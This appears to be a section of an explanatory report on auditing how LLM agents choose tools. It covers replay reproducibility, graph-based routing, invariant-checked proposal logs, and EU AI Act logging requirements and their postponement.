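Replaying a dispatch decision requires the exact model version and settings and the complete input, including the conversation, the instructions and every tool definition in its original order. The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) stores only hashes of its prompts and replies by default, to limit the data it keeps. An auditor can use these hashes to check that a saved copy is genuine, but can't recover a prompt from them. The shop therefore also needs the separate, restricted store of full text that Shah and Kathrotia suggest.

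Replays should use the same settings as the live system. Temperature, for example, controls how random a model's output is. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) tests agents at a temperature of 1.0, the default for most providers, to measure their consistency as deployed. If the shop replayed the complaint at a temperature of 0, the agent might choose billing nearly every time, which would hide an error that affects three customers in ten.

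Exact repetition is often impossible with a hosted model. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains that output can vary even at temperature 0, because rounding errors depend on how the server groups requests. Its method therefore reports how often the replayed action matches the original. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) cites more encouraging results, with over 98% of tokens identical in tests with fixed settings and exact repetition in others on fixed hardware. But if the one token that differs begins the tool's name, the agent makes a different choice. Such differences matter less when the shop is estimating a rate, since it expects the choices to vary.

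A change of model is more serious. *BiasBusters* (2025) describes a first round of DeepSeek tests in which the model's choices between similar tools varied unusually widely. The tests had used a general address that always served the latest version, and the provider had updated the model between runs without notice, so all the DeepSeek tests had to be repeated. An auditor who replays a complaint months later could mistake the effect of such an update for evidence that the original error was a fluke. If the provider has withdrawn the old model, replay is impossible.

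Some systems use "replay" to mean something else. The system in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) stores each reply from a model or tool and returns it when the same request comes up again. This can rebuild what happened step by step, but it can't show how likely the model was to make a given choice, because it doesn't call the model again.

### Routing with a graph

Another approach moves as many choices as possible out of the model and into a program whose logic anyone can inspect. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (Bholani, 2026) represents tools as points in a graph and gives each connection a numerical weight. A standard algorithm then finds the path from the request to the goal with the lowest total weight. In one example, the program looks up the customer, sends a refund through the payment service Stripe and confirms it by email, a path with a total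 weight of 4. If Stripe and email both fail, the program sets the weights of their connections to infinity and finds a path through another payment service and text messages, with a total weight of 6. An auditor can recalculate both paths and get the same answer every time.

The system calls a language model only when no path is left or a risk check stops the request. Across 19 scenarios, it made 9 model calls, while an agent that consulted the model at every step made 123. Both handled all 19 scenarios correctly. A fixed workflow with a backup for each single failure handled 16 correctly, and in the other three it skipped steps without reporting an error.

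These results come from simulated tools and a scripted stand-in for the language model, so they show that the routing logic works but not how it would perform with real customers. More importantly for misrouting, the graph chooses a path only after simple classifiers have decided what the customer wants, and Bholani assumed that these classifiers never erred. If one of them read "I was charged twice" as a request for a refund, the program would find the lowest-weight path to sending the wrong refund. It would log no failure, because every tool would have worked. The language model also still has to make hard judgements, such as what to offer a customer when every payment service is down.

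### Logging every proposal

*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes a system in which models can propose actions but not carry them out. A human expert writes an ontology, a formal description of the things, processes and rules in a field. A language model then helps derive from it the agents' roles and a list of invariants, conditions that must always hold. Each agent receives only the information its role requires. A central program checks every proposal against the invariants, then approves it, rejects it or escalates it to a person.

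In Sterling's example, two agents share a $100,000 budget. One wants to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. The budget covers either amount but not both, so agents that can't see each other's plans might overspend. The central program approves whichever proposal it handles first and rejects the other. Every decision adds exactly one entry to a log that allows no deletions, and a rejection includes the invariant the proposal would have broken. Sterling proves that no change the program approves can break an invariant, whatever the models propose.

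This fully explains to an auditor why the system accepted or refused a proposal, but not why a model made it. The proof also depends on which invariants the system checks. If an agent misread the complaint and proposed a refund for damaged goods, the shop's rule about duplicate charges would not apply, and the log would correctly record that the refund had broken no invariant. Like logs of tool calls, the log also misses omissions, because an agent that proposes nothing leaves no entry.

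Both designs therefore make the later part of a dispatch easy to audit, but a classifier or a model still interprets the request. They suit fields with stable, written rules, such as medical billing, where Sterling developed the method. They would help less with an agent that chooses among thousands of skills, because somebody would first have to describe every skill in the graph or the ontology.

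### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include some systems used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in certain products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. An agent that screens job applicants would probably count as high-risk, while one that handles refunds for a shop probably would not.

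Under the Act's Article 12, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* gives the text, which requires logs to cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications and monitor the system in use. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the times of each use and the people who verified a match. It doesn't mention the options a system rejected, the reasons for a choice or protection against tampering. A provider could therefore probably meet the wording of Article 12 with a log that doesn't let an auditor tell a substitution from an over-dispatch.

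Providers must keep the logs they control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* sets out. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, the company's draft guide to the Act, gives the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems.

These duties don't apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026,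 standards bodies had by then published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. The logging standard could still require more detail than the article does.
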